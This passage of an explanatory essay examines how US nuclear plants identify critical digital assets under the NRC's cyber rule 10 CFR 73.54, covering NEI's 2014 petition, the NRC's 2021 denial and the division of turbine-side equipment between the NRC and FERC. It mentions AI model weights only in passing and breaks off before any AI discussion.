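# Deciding Which Digital Systems a Nuclear Plant Must Protect: Critical Digital Assets under 10 CFR 73.54, and What the Record Offers AI Labs

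## The plant, the threat and the bodies that set the rules

In March 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants in the United States, issued a rule requiring the plants to protect certain computers against cyber attack. The rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, is cited as 10 CFR 73.54, after its section in the Code of Federal Regulations. It does not list the computers, so each licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating license, must analyze its own systems, identify the ones an attacker could use to do harm, and defend those. The industry calls the devices and programs on the resulting list critical digital assets (CDAs).

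Drawing up that list has proved harder than the NRC expected, and people have argued over it for more than fifteen years. Much of the argument would be familiar to any organization that has a few things it must not lose control of and thousands of machines around them. AI developers now face a version of the same problem with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### How a plant makes power

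A nuclear power plant uses heat from its reactor to boil water. Uranium atoms in the fuel split and release heat and neutrons, the neutrons split more atoms, and water pumped through the core carries the heat away. In a boiling-water reactor, that water turns to steam and goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurized-water reactor, the more common type in the United States, high pressure keeps the core water liquid, and its heat passes through metal tubes to a second circuit of water, which boils. In both types, the steam spins a turbine, which drives a generator that feeds the grid through a switchyard. A condenser turns the used steam back into water, and pumps return it to be heated again.

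Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping in control rods that absorb neutrons, a fast shutdown called a scram or trip. But they cannot stop the radioactive material in the fuel from decaying and giving off heat. In the first moments after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output, or around 200 megawatts in a large unit. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts. Spent fuel, which plants store in deep pools of water after it leaves the reactor, also needs cooling. So most of the equipment that matters for public safety has one of three jobs: stopping the chain reaction, keeping water on the fuel, or holding in the radioactive material if both of those fail.

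The balance of plant is everything outside the reactor systems, mainly the turbine, the generator and their supporting equipment, such as the condenser and the pumps that return water to be boiled again. In a pressurized-water plant, the boundary is roughly where the steam pipes leave the thick-walled containment building.

The line between the reactor and the turbine building is clear enough on a floor plan, but events on the turbine side can affect the reactor. When a turbine stops suddenly at high power, the reactor is making far more heat than the steam system can use, and the protection system will usually shut it down. When the water returning to the reactor is too cold, the water in the core becomes denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which raises the reactor's power. A digital controller on a water heater in the turbine building can therefore change reactivity, the measure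 of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. Because the same controller also helps keep electricity on the grid, two regulators came to have a claim on it.

### The attacker and the functions at stake

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines an attacker, the design basis threat, and requires licensees to defend against that attacker "with high assurance". It does not expect a plant to withstand every imaginable attack. According to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, such definitions have been in its regulations since 1979, and it revises them as the threat changes.

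The current definition of the design basis threat is in 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*. The part on sabotage describes physical assault in detail. The attackers may have military training and be willing to kill or be killed. They may come in several groups through several entry points, with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from somebody inside. Separate items cover an internal threat, a truck bomb and a boat bomb. The last item reads, in full, "A cyber attack." The NRC added it through a final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), four years after it first ordered plants to account for more kinds of cyber attack.

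Those three words don't specify how skilled, patient or well funded the cyber attacker is. The NRC may have told licensees more in private, since it withholds the substance of its earlier security orders. But going by the public text, a licensee cannot use the attacker's abilities to decide which computers matter, so it has to start with what the plant must keep doing and identify which computers could stop it.

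The threat definition is meant to prevent radiological sabotage at a power plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (10 CFR 73.2) describe this as any deliberate act against a plant, or a component of one, that "could directly or indirectly endanger the public health and safety by exposure to radiation". The word "indirectly" is important because it extends the definition beyond an attacker who opens a valve and drains the coolant to one who silences the alarms at the fence so that somebody else can walk in and reach the valve.

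Licensees must protect a set of functions, which the NRC groups as safety, security and emergency preparedness (SSEP).

Safety covers two classes of equipment. Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which governs reactor licensing, reserves the term "safety-related" for equipment that must work during and after an accident to keep the coolant in its pipes, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, and limit the radiation that reaches people off the site. "Important to safety" is a wider and much less sharply defined term for whatever gives reasonable assurance that the plant can run without undue risk to the public. Security functions are those of the guard force and its equipment, including access control, intrusion alarms and the stations where officers watch the cameras. Emergency preparedness covers the plant's ability to recognize a release, warn the authorities and help them protect the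 people nearby, and it includes off-site communications. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021) explains that emergency systems fall under the rule, even though a radio used in an emergency cannot melt fuel, because they are essential for limiting the consequences of sabotage that has already succeeded.

### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

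The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial reactors and other civilian uses of nuclear material through licensing, inspection and enforcement, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The name covers both the Commission itself, which has up to five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and its staff of engineers, lawyers and inspectors.

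The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the US grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the grid's standards and submits them to FERC for approval. These include the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for cyber security. A turbine controller can matter both to FERC and NERC, which are concerned with a reliable electricity supply, and to the NRC, which is concerned with radiation exposure.

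The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, has no public authority, but it writes most of the guidance that plants use to decide what the cyber rule covers.

The documents these bodies produce differ in legal force. A regulation binds every licensee it applies to. The NRC normally publishes a proposed text, takes public comments, and then issues a final version. A proposal has no binding force until it is adopted. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published that June, would revise many subjects, including cyber security, but plants have no duty to follow it unless the Commission adopts it. An order also binds, but only the licensees who receive it, and the NRC can issue one without public comment.

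In a Commission policy decision, the members vote on how the staff should interpret an existing rule. The wording stays the same, but what inspectors look for can change a good deal, as it did in October 2010, when the Commission decided that the cyber rule covered some balance-of-plant equipment.

In a regulatory guide, the NRC staff describe a method they will accept for meeting a regulation. A licensee may use another method if it satisfies the regulation. Industry guidance from NEI has no legal force on its own, but the staff can endorse it as acceptable.

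Guidance documents are voluntary, but a company can become bound by the methods in them. The cyber rule required every licensee to submit a cyber security plan for approval by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) made the approved plan part of the plant's licensing basis, the commitments on which its license rests. A company that copies a method from a guidance document into its plan is therefore bound to that method, and it must ask the NRC before making any change that would make the plan less effective.

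Four guidance documents recur throughout the dispute over scope:

- Regulatory Guide 5.71, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), sets out the staff's own method for the whole job, from identifying critical digital assets to protecting them, with a template for the plan. The NRC revised it in February 2023, and Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that the new version refers to industry guidance on identifying the assets.
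- NEI 08-09, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), is the industry's counterpart, with its own model plan and its own catalog of protective measures.
- NEI 10-04 is the industry's method for deciding which systems and assets fall under the rule in the first place.
- NEI 13-10 is the industry's method for deciding how much protection each of those assets needs.

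### From security orders to a rule

Before 2001, computers were a small part of running an American nuclear plant. The cyber rule grew out of the NRC's review of security after the September 11 attacks. On February 25, 2002, the agency ordered plants to take interim security measures, some of which dealt with cyber vulnerabilities. Another order, on April 29, 2003, revised the design basis threat and required licensees to address additional characteristics of a cyber attack. The details of both orders are not public.

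Plants had been ordered to deal with cyber weaknesses but not told how to find them. The NRC turned to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research center, where a team wrote the agency's *Cyber Security Self-Assessment Method for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, published in October 2004. The document used the term "critical digital asset" five years before the rule, and the second of its six steps was to identify such assets.

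The method begins with forming a team from several disciplines. In stage one, the team gathers the plant's cyber security policies and practices. In stage two, it identifies the critical digital assets and makes a first estimate of how compromising each one would affect the plant's critical systems. In stage three, it reviews each asset on paper, then checks that review by walking through the plant and running electronic tests. The team next rates how susceptible each asset is to attack and combines that rating with a second look at the consequences to estimate the risk. Finally, it compares possible countermeasures with their costs and recommends the worthwhile ones to management.

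Its treatment of connections has held up best. If a device exchanges information with a critical digital asset, the team must assess that device as carefully as the asset itself, even if the exchange is by "sneaker-net", where somebody carries a disk from one machine to another. If there are too many connections to follow, the team must record the asset as having vulnerable connections and account for this in the risk estimate.

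None of this was compulsory. The document appeared in the NRC's NUREG series of technical reports, and according to a notice at the front, only laws, regulations, licenses and orders impose binding requirements. NEI used the document to write a cyber security program for the industry, NEI 04-04, which the NRC staff accepted as an interim approach in December 2005.

In October 2006 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its power reactor security rules that included a short paragraph on computers in the section on physical protection. The final rule of March 27, 2009 moved that paragraph to a new section, 73.54, partly because cyber security calls for expertise that a guard force would not necessarily have, and partly because a separate section would be easier to extend to other kinds of facility. Plants had until November 23, 2009 to submit their cyber security plans.

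When the staff's guide followed in January 2010, the NRC stated that the 2004 method was not an acceptable way to comply with the new rule. The differences are easy to miss because both documents have a step for identifying critical digital assets. Under the 2004 method, listing a device led to an inquiry that could find extra protection was not worth the money. Under the guide, listing a device brings a prescribed set of security controls, which the staff adapted from the "high impact" baseline of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets computer security standards for US agencies. Its catalog ran to more than 100 controls in 18 families.

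### What a longer list costs, and what a shorter one risks

Each listed device costs a licensee money because listing it brings obligations beyond the security controls themselves. Under 10 CFR 73.54, a licensee must evaluate any modification to a listed asset before making it. It must also keep the supporting records until the NRC terminates the license, which can take decades, and its analysis is subject to periodic inspection. Inspections began in 2013, and by 2016 the NRC had completed a first round at every licensee.

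NEI complained in 2014 that the rule had plants applying controls to hundreds or thousands of digital assets, most of them with no direct bearing on radiological sabotage. It gave fax machines, pagers and certain calculators as examples. The NRC rejected NEI's petition in 2021 but acknowledged that plants had listed far more assets than it had estimated in 2009, and that it had therefore underestimated the cost of the rule. It attributed the difference to licensees being conservative about what to include, not to the rule's wording.

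Licensees were understandably conservative. Failing to identify an asset can violate the rule, and inspectors had already found such violations by early 2014. Listing a harmless pager costs money, but an inspector is unlikely to cite a licensee for it.

Leaving a device off the list can also weaken security. In the same decision, the NRC held that a device that could not itself damage the core still falls under the rule if it could serve as an attack pathway, a route from one system to another. NEI had given hand-held calibration devices as one example of equipment that did not belong on the list, and some of them probably don't. But a calibration device that connects to the instruments it checks can carry an attacker's code to them, and if the licensee has left it off the list, it gets none of the controls that the plan reserves for critical digital assets.

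## Reading the rule: which functions and harms bring a system into scope

Whether that calibration device belongs on the list depends on a few sentences in 10 CFR 73.54. They contain two different tests for which computers a plant must protect, and one test produces a much longer list than the other. These sentences have not changed since 2009. The rule's only amendment, in 2015, concerned notifying the NRC of cyber events.

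### What the text requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission begins, in paragraph (a), with the goal. Each licensee must provide "high assurance" that its computers, communication systems and networks have adequate protection from any cyber attack that falls within the design basis threat. Taken alone, that would reach every computer on the site, including the ones that run the payroll. Paragraph (a)(1) narrows it. The licensee must protect the systems and networks "associated with" any of the following:

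- safety-related and important-to-safety functions;
- security functions;
- emergency preparedness functions, "including offsite communications";
- support systems and equipment which, "if compromised, would adversely ..." any of those functions.

The section does not define "associated with", and the phrase has no clear limit. A controller that runs an emergency cooling pump is associated with a safety function. So is the instrument a technician uses to calibrate the pump's flow meter and, on a broad reading, the computer that schedules the technician's visit.

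The last item on the list covers support systems, which other equipment needs in order to run, such as electrical power or the ventilation that keeps a room of electronics cool. Unlike the three items above it, this one requires the licensee to consider what would happen if somebody compromised the system. Ventilation for the cabinets that shut down the reactor would probably qualify, but ventilation for the visitor center would not.

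Paragraph (a)(2) requires the licensee to protect the systems identified in (a)(1) from cyber attacks that would harm the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, deny access to systems, services or data, or harm the operation of systems, networks and their equipment.

Paragraph (b)(1) requires the licensee to analyze its digital systems and networks and identify "those assets that must be protected" to satisfy paragraph (a). The unit narrows here from systems and networks to assets, which in practice means individual devices and programs. The phrase also suggests that a covered system can contain assets that need no protection, but the paragraph's only standard for telling them apart is its reference back to (a).

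Paragraph (c)(4) applies to assets already on the list and does not affect which assets go on it. The cyber security program must ensure that the functions of these assets "are not adversely impacted due to cyber attacks". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this requirement answered a commenter's complaint that the 2006 draft left no room for measures to keep equipment working during an attack.

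### The same fax machine under both tests

NEI's fax machine example shows how the two tests give different results. Suppose the machine is in the room where a plant's emergency staff gather, and they use it to send the county written notices after telephoning the news.

Under the association test, the licensee asks whether the machine belongs to a protected function. It does, because the rule names off-site communications and the machine is used for little else. An engineer can settle the question in a minute without knowing how the machine works.

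Under the adverse-impact test, the licensee asks what an attacker could do to the function through the machine. If the attacker could only disable it, staff would read the notice over the telephone and the county would still get its warning on time. Because emergency notification would still work, the licensee does not list the machine as a critical digital asset.

That second answer takes much more effort to defend. The licensee has to show that the telephone does not depend on the same line, that staff would notice if the fax failed, and that an attacker could not use the machine to send the county a false notice, such as one telling residents to stay indoors when they should leave. If it can't show all of that, the machine goes back on the list.

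### How the wording changed between 2006 and 2009

The 2006 proposal had only the adverse-impact test. It covered computer systems that, if compromised, "would likely adversely impact safety, security, and emergency preparedness". Under that test, a plant could reasonably have argued that a fax machine with a good substitute was out of scope.

In the final rule, the Commission replaced that sentence with the four-item list, which applies this kind of condition only to support systems. The Commission also dropped the word "likely."

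The Nuclear Regulatory Commission presented this as clarification. A commenter had objected that the proposal did not define "protected computer system", so the Commission dropped the term and listed the systems it meant in more detail. Another commenter wanted "emergency response" in place of "emergency preparedness". The Commission refused because it used "emergency response" for one data link that transmits key plant readings, and it wanted to cover everything staff use in an emergency, including monitoring systems and communications on and off the site. In its replies to commenters on paragraph (a), the Commission did not mention any move from an impact test to an association test.

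### The industry's petition

In June 2014, after five years of working with the new wording, NEI asked the NRC to change it. In *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, Pietrangelo (2014), the institute's chief nuclear officer, argued that the rule's scope no longer matched its purpose.

He read the rule's purpose as preventing radiological sabotage. Paragraph (a) ties the required protection to the design basis threat, which for a power plant is radiological sabotage. He also collected statements from inside the NRC. In a January 2010 letter, a division director described the rule's "primary intent" as protecting systems whose compromise could lead to a sabotage event. That September, Commissioner William Ostendorff wrote that the rule was meant for digital equipment whose compromise could result in radiological sabotage.

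Next, Pietrangelo argued that radiological sabotage already has an established measure: significant core damage or sabotage of the spent fuel. Under 10 CFR 73.55, the section on physical protection, a plant must design its defenses to prevent those two outcomes, and the cyber program is part of those defenses. This is the best supported step in the petition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had written in 2009 that it measured a licensee's performance against sabotage by whether it could prevent these outcomes, partly because engineers can assess them by accepted standards.

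Plants also already identify the equipment involved by working out "target sets", which are combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant core damage unless operators took extraordinary action. They position vehicle barriers to protect the people and equipment needed to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. Pietrangelo counted five kinds of attack in the design basis threat and saw no reason for a plant to protect one set of equipment against four of them and a much larger set against the fifth, cyber attack.

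So he proposed that paragraph (a)(1) require licensees to protect the systems and networks associated with equipment that is "necessary to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage", or "whose failure would cause a reactor scram". The new text would drop the separate items for security, emergency preparedness and support systems. The clause about scrams does not follow from the rest of the argument, as the petition more or less admitted. NEI included it so that the turbine-side equipment the Commission had brought under the rule in its October 2010 policy decision would stay under a single cyber regulator.

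Pietrangelo offered two kinds of evidence that the existing wording was flawed. One was an industry benchmarking exercise, which found that less than 10 percent of the assets plants had identified were associated with safety-related functions and less than 1 percent had any connection to radiological sabotage. NEI had presented these figures to the Commission in a closed briefing that February. The figures are the industry's own, and the smaller one presumably depends on NEI's narrow view of what counts as a connection to sabotage.

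The other evidence came from the first 24 inspections, in which the NRC had recorded 33 violations connected with identifying digital assets, even though plants had NRC-endorsed guidance. Pietrangelo thought these violations had little or no safety significance and showed that licensees and inspectors understood the rule differently.

He also objected that the public had no opportunity to comment on the list in (a)(1), because the proposal did not contain it. *Nuclear Energy Institute Comments on Proposed Power Reactor Security Requirements* (Waiters, 2007), sent to the NRC in March 2007, set out the institute's detailed objections to the proposal, "written from the perspective of a literal reading" of the text. But that text contained an impact test, and the association wording came two years later.

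### What the commenters added

The NRC asked for public comment on the petition and received 19 submissions by December 2014. Fifteen supported NEI, two opposed it, and two made other observations about the wording. Eleven suggested putting NEI's change into a rule on reporting cyber events that the agency was already drafting, but the NRC finished that rule in 2015 without the change.

The supporters mostly talked about equipment. In nine submissions, they gave examples of what they thought the rule should not cover, including wireless controls for cranes, business computers, cameras and converters between types of network cable. Two submissions named the plant process computer.

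The most detailed complaint concerned backup valve position indicators, which an operator may check in an abnormal situation to see whether a valve is open or shut. One commenter said NRC inspectors had interpreted "critical digital assets" to include these indicators, which added hundreds of components to a plant's program. The commenter argued that an attack on an indicator might delay an operator's response but would not affect plant safety.

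Some supporters wanted different limits from NEI's. One suggested that the rule cover only target sets, the security equipment that a plant formally relies on, and reactor trips and disturbances that an outsider could cause from beyond the protected area (the fenced zone around the plant's main buildings). Others thought that locked areas, isolated networks, control over changes and routine testing already protected most of the equipment well enough, and that emergency communications had plenty of backups.

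The opponents argued that attacks on safety and important-to-safety functions could cause or contribute to a core melt. They added that a plant that lost its emergency communications could not meet existing requirements to notify responders. One opponent wanted the rule strengthened and pointed out that isolating a network does not stop a well-meaning employee from plugging in an infected storage device.

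### The NRC's answer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied the petition in August 2021, seven years after NEI filed it. It agreed that a cyber security program must protect against significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage, and that target sets define what a plant must guard against physical attack. But it did not accept that the list of protected computers should therefore be limited to those needed to prevent these two harms.

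The agency's main reason was that a cyber attack can lead to sabotage indirectly. It said it had made a "conscious and deliberate decision" to include computers that could affect safety, security and emergency preparedness functions, knowing that many of them could not damage the core on their own. Some of these computers, such as access-control systems, run defenses that a plant needs during an attack. Others matter only because an attacker could use them to reach something important that they are connected to.

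The NRC responded to a slightly narrower proposal than the one in NEI's amendment. It described the petition as limiting protection to assets that could "directly cause" core damage or spent fuel sabotage, or whose failure would trip the reactor. NEI's proposed text covered equipment "necessary to prevent" those outcomes, which might well include a plant's access-control system.

NEI's draft also kept the phrase "associated with". A hand-held device for calibrating the instruments that shut down the reactor is associated with equipment necessary to prevent core damage, so the amendment would arguably have put back on the list one of the devices NEI most wanted removed. The NRC's use of "directly" had a precedent in Pietrangelo's covering letter, which complained about assets with "no direct relationship to radiological sabotage". The petition did not explain how a plant should treat assets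 with an indirect relationship.

The two sides differ more clearly on emergency preparedness. Under NEI's measure, the rule does not cover an emergency radio, because the radio does nothing to prevent core damage. The NRC covers emergency systems because they limit harm afterwards. Excluding them as a class requires reading the rule as concerned only with preventing a release, and not with protecting the plant's neighbors after one. But the statute's purpose is to protect public health and safety, and the official definition of sabotage concerns endangering the public, so the NRC has the stronger argument on this point.

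To justify the lack of public comment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on the "logical outgrowth" doctrine of US administrative law. It lets an agency change a rule between the proposal and the final version without asking for comments again if, roughly, readers of the proposal should have seen the change coming. The agency held that the 2006 proposal had given licensees notice that they would have to protect computers whose compromise could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and that the 2009 final text had not significantly changed any requirement.

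That answer commits the NRC to reading "associated with" more narrowly than it may sound. If the 2009 text requires no more than the 2006 text did, a device must be able to harm a protected function to be in scope.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted this consequence in responding to NEI's complaint about long lists. It expected plants to protect only the digital assets that "could adversely impact SSEP functions," not every asset associated with those functions. Each licensee was to identify these assets through the analysis that paragraph (b)(1) requires, so whether a fax machine, a radio or a calibration device belonged on the list depended on the plant. The agency attributed the long lists to caution and said revised guidance could address them.

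The NRC told the industry that the rule already limited which systems had to be protected, and that licensees had been slow to apply that limit.

The violations make this explanation harder to accept. Licensees who supposedly listed too many devices had also left off some that inspectors thought belonged on the list. Some of those omissions may have been ordinary oversights, and the NRC said that during the early stages it did not cite licensees who had made a "good faith" effort. The NRC blamed neither problem on the wording, but licensees who understood which devices the rule covered would not usually make both errors.

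### Is the filter in the text?

The NRC placed its filter in paragraph (a)(2), which is an odd place for it because that paragraph does not mention safety, security or emergency preparedness. It lists harms to computers, namely corrupted data, blocked access and disrupted operation. An attacker who jams the fax machine has denied access to a service, so the machine meets (a)(2) even if the county still gets all its information by telephone. Almost any successful attack on any device will cause at least one of the listed harms, so the paragraph, read literally, removes almost nothing from a list of systems to protect.

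Paragraph (a)(2) was probably carried over from the threat definition as a statement of what an attacker can do. It lists much the same harms, in the same order, as a description of the cyber attacker that Pietrangelo quotes from the NRC's 2007 rule on the design basis threat. That description gives the attacker the ability to "modify or destroy data and programming code, deny access to systems", and stop a computer and the equipment it controls from operating. A licensee can't use a list of the attacker's abilities to determine which of its own machines matter.

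The Nuclear Regulatory Commission came close to conceding that the criteria in (a)(2) do not include an effect on SSEP functions. It defined critical digital assets as those that meet the criteria "and, if compromised, could adversely impact SSEP functions". The second condition would be unnecessary if the criteria already included such an effect.

Paragraph (b)(1) and the 2006 wording better support the filter. The phrase "those assets that must be protected" in (b)(1) would be strange if every associated device qualified automatically, because the licensee would need only an inventory, not an analysis. The 2006 wording is relevant given the agency's position that the requirement never changed.

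The NRC was already applying the filter before 2021, when it used the filter to dispose of a petition. A commenter on the 2006 proposal had asked how the rule would affect the video recording systems that the physical security regulation requires. These systems are plainly associated with a security function. But when the NRC issued the final rule in 2009, it replied that plants did not have to include them, though they might come into scope if a plant's own analysis showed that they met the criteria in (a)(2). So the NRC thought from the beginning that association was not enough, but the paragraph it cited, (a)(2), does not contain the test.

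The strongest evidence on the other side is the item on support systems, which includes an adverse-impact condition that the three items above it lack. Lawyers generally presume that such a difference is deliberate. If it is, a device associated with a safety function is in scope whatever its compromise would do, and impact matters only for support equipment. NEI understood the rule this way when it complained that licensees had to act "without considering the nexus" between an attack and sabotage.

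NEI was not consistent about it, though. In explaining NEI's amendment, Pietrangelo wrote that the analysis under (b)(1) must identify the systems whose compromise would adversely impact the equipment that prevents core damage. NEI had proposed no change to (b)(1), and its amended (a)(1) still used "associated with". So NEI, like the NRC, assumed that licensees would consider impact in their analysis. They disagreed over which functions had to be affected.

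So the text of 73.54 leaves room for a filter without defining one. The standard the NRC described is an interpretation, though a reasonable one with good support in the rule's history.

Some details of the interpretation are also unsettled. The regulation describes impacts with "would", while the denial uses "could", a lower threshold. An attacker could use the fax machine to send the county a convincing false notice. Whether an attack on the machine would damage the notification function is less clear, and a licensee might honestly answer no.

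In another small change to a draft of the denial, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that licensees could identify the "safety and security significance" of their digital assets, instead of their "risk significance". Risk normally covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so the final wording gives licensees less encouragement to exclude a device because an attack on it seems unlikely.

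### What each reading means for a plant

The association test is easy for a licensee to apply in the first year but expensive over the next few decades. Its engineers list every digital device that has something to do with a protected function, including the fax machine and the hundreds of valve indicators. Inspectors will rarely find anything missing, but the licensee must then maintain the required controls and records for every device on the list. Pietrangelo noted that staff with access to, extensive knowledge of or administrative control over the systems covered by 73.54 need updated criminal and credit checks at least every three years and a psychological reassessment within five years, so a longer list also means screening more employees.

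A licensee that uses the adverse-impact test has to justify each exclusion in writing to an inspector who may disagree. To exclude a valve indicator, the licensee would need to know more than that it is a backup, including how long an operator could manage without it and whether a false reading is worse than a blank screen. An operator who sees "shut" when the valve is open may confidently do the wrong thing. If the analysis is wrong, the device is left unprotected and the licensee may be in violation.

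The adverse-impact test also produces a short list only if the licensee can limit attack pathways. At a plant where most devices are on shared networks, counting every possible pathway could bring back nearly everything the question about functions had removed. A plant that isolates its important systems has fewer pathways to trace, so it can justify a shorter list.

According to the denial, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not require additional controls for a critical digital asset if the licensee can show that existing plant controls already protect it from cyber attack. This reduces the work that follows from listing a device, though the licensee still has to do the analysis.

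A licensee can cite the denial in an argument with an inspector as a published account of how the NRC reads its rule, but the denial did not change the regulation. In 2014 NEI had considered asking for revised guidance and decided against it, reasoning that guidance, unlike an amended rule, would not keep the agency's position consistent over the long term. Seven years later, the NRC offered revised guidance. Plants could shorten their lists without a new rule, as the agency said, but NEI was right that an interpretation is less secure than a regulation. The NRC did not propose rewriting the rule until 2026.

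The denial also did not settle the examples that had started the argument. When asked about the plant process computer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the answer depended on each plant's own analysis, and it gave much the same reply about fax machines and valve indicators. Two plants with the same model of computer can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the rule.

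## Dividing the plant between the nuclear and the grid regulator

A licensee has to know whose rule applies to a device before it can assess what an attacker could do through it. When the NRC issued its cyber rule in March 2009, nobody had settled whether that rule or FERC's covered the equipment in the turbine building, which matters to both agencies. By the end of 2010 the NRC's rule covered all of this equipment, on the ground that it can affect the reactor. That reasoning later led licensees to add a great many devices to their lists of critical digital assets.

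### How the gap opened

In January 2008 FERC issued Order No. 706, which approved eight mandatory CIP standards for companies that own, run or use the grid, including those that operate power stations. Each standard exempted "facilities regulated by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission".

The NRC regulates every commercial nuclear plant in the country, so the exemption from the grid standards seemed to cover the whole site. The cyber rule the NRC was then drafting would cover only part of it. At a public meeting of the two commissions on April 8, 2008, NRC staff warned that their requirements were "not going to extend to power continuity systems", meaning the equipment that keeps a plant generating. A turbine control system would then be exempt from the grid standards because it was inside a nuclear plant, and outside the NRC's rule because it did not directly serve reactor safety, security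 or emergency response.

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), a clarification proposed that September, read the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the parts of a plant that the NRC regulated. FERC expected that a nuclear plant would probably contain critical computers unrelated to reactor safety, and it wanted the CIP standards to apply to them.

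NRC staff supported the idea but warned that its wording could be misread. In comments that November, they explained that people in the nuclear industry used "facility" to mean the entire plant, including cooling towers and switchyards, although the agency did not directly regulate much of that equipment (NRC, 2008). A licensee who read "facilities regulated by the NRC" that way might conclude that the CIP standards applied to no part of its plant. FERC took the advice and switched to the NRC's phrase for the individual parts of a plant, "structures, systems and components".

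### The industry's case that there was no gap

FERC received comments from 23 parties, 17 of which owned or operated nuclear plants. NEI led the opposition, arguing that the NRC's authority already covered any equipment that might need cyber protection. FERC (2009) responded to this argument in Order No. 706-B, issued on March 19, 2009, eight days before the NRC published its own rule.

NEI pointed to its cyber security program, NEI 04-04, which it said every plant had put in place by May 2008. The program covered the turbine side out to the first breaker between the main transformer and the switchyard. NEI considered it binding because NRC inspectors could fault a licensee for failing to meet a self-imposed standard. FERC called the program commendable but voluntary. Congress had required mandatory standards for the grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and breaking a promise to a trade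 association carried no civil penalties. NRC staff had also denied NEI's claim that they could enforce the program on equipment unrelated to safety, security or emergency preparedness.

NEI also relied on the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which makes plants monitor how well their maintenance works. The rule covers some equipment that is not safety-related, including anything whose failure could cause a scram or set off a safety system. NEI argued that these were the same systems that kept a plant generating. But when the NRC wrote the rule in 1991, it considered covering the whole plant and instead limited the balance-of-plant equipment to that "whose failure could most directly threaten public health and safety". FERC therefore concluded that some equipment must fall outside the rule.

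NEI's last argument concerned the cyber rule, which covers support systems whose compromise would harm a protected function. NEI argued that most turbine-side systems support both reactor safety and power generation, and that their failure could cause a scram. It said "few, if any" systems in a typical plant served generation alone. FERC read the provision as covering only part of the balance of plant.

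On this last point FERC relied on what NRC staff had told it about the NRC's rule, which was reasonable at the time. But nineteen months later the NRC's commissioners adopted a reading very close to NEI's. NEI's 2008 position is also hard to reconcile with its later one. To keep FERC out in 2008, it wrote that the NRC regulated any equipment with a "direct or indirect impact" on safety, security or emergency response. In its 2014 petition, PRM-73-18, it objected to protecting assets with no direct relationship to sabotage.

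### FERC's default and its exceptions

FERC had originally proposed to apply the CIP standards to whatever the NRC's rule left out, but the comments showed that nobody could say what that was. NRC staff thought many turbine-side components would fall outside their rule, the industry thought almost none would, and the answer seemed likely to differ from plant to plant.

So in Order No. 706-B, FERC reversed the default and made all balance-of-plant equipment subject to the CIP standards. A licensee who believed the NRC's rule covered a particular piece of equipment could ask NERC for an exception from the standards. FERC expected NERC to consult the NRC on each request, and FERC staff would oversee the process.

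This closed the gap because equipment that nobody had yet classified would still have a regulator. It also put the burden of proof on the licensee, who knew the plant best. The burden was limited because the standards did not require every control on every device. An owner would first use CIP-002 to work out which of its computers were critical to the grid.

FERC called this a bright-line rule. The rule relied on the industry's assurance that licensees already clearly separated equipment for reactor safety, security or emergency response from the balance of plant. FirstEnergy, a utility, objected that much of the equipment classed as balance of plant could indirectly affect safety or emergency response. Ontario's grid operator and the transmission company Hydro One thought it impossible to separate equipment that mattered to the reactor from equipment that mattered to the grid, because a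 nuclear plant works as one connected system.

Their objection is technically sound, because a feedwater heater on the turbine side can change the reactor's power. A company could use FERC's line to work out which inspector to expect, but not what harm an attack on a given device might do.

### One regulator or two

Supporters of a single regulator mostly cited practical burdens. NEI, the Edison Electric Institute (the utilities' trade association) and several plant owners expected overlapping or contradictory requirements, two rounds of inspections, and duplicate records and training. FirstEnergy also argued that sorting a plant's equipment into two groups for two sets of cyber rules could be unsafe, and that the task was beyond FERC's general expertise. Canada was a working example, since its nuclear regulator has authority over the whole plant.

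FERC called the complaints about burden speculative. No commenter had identified a CIP standard that conflicted with the NRC's cyber rule, and a licensee could write one operating manual to satisfy both.

The more serious argument for two regulators was that they had different purposes. Congress had told FERC to oversee mandatory standards for everyone who owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid, and FERC wanted those standards to apply uniformly. The NRC's job is to protect the public from the hazards of nuclear material. In Order No. 706-B, FERC cited a 1983 Supreme Court decision, *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, on the limits of that role. The NRC would have no particular reason to look for an attack that could take a large generator off the grid without endangering the reactor.

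The strength of this argument depends on how many devices matter to the grid but not to the reactor. If there are only a few, a second regulator adds a lot of paperwork for little protection, but if there are many, giving the whole plant to the NRC leaves them with an agency whose mandate doesn't cover them. Nobody had counted these devices in 2009, and the next step was supposed to produce something like a count.

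### Every plant gives the same answer

In December 2009 the NRC and NERC signed a memorandum of understanding on how they would handle their overlapping authority, including requests for exceptions. Earlier that year the NRC had made a more general agreement with FERC on grid reliability and plant safety.

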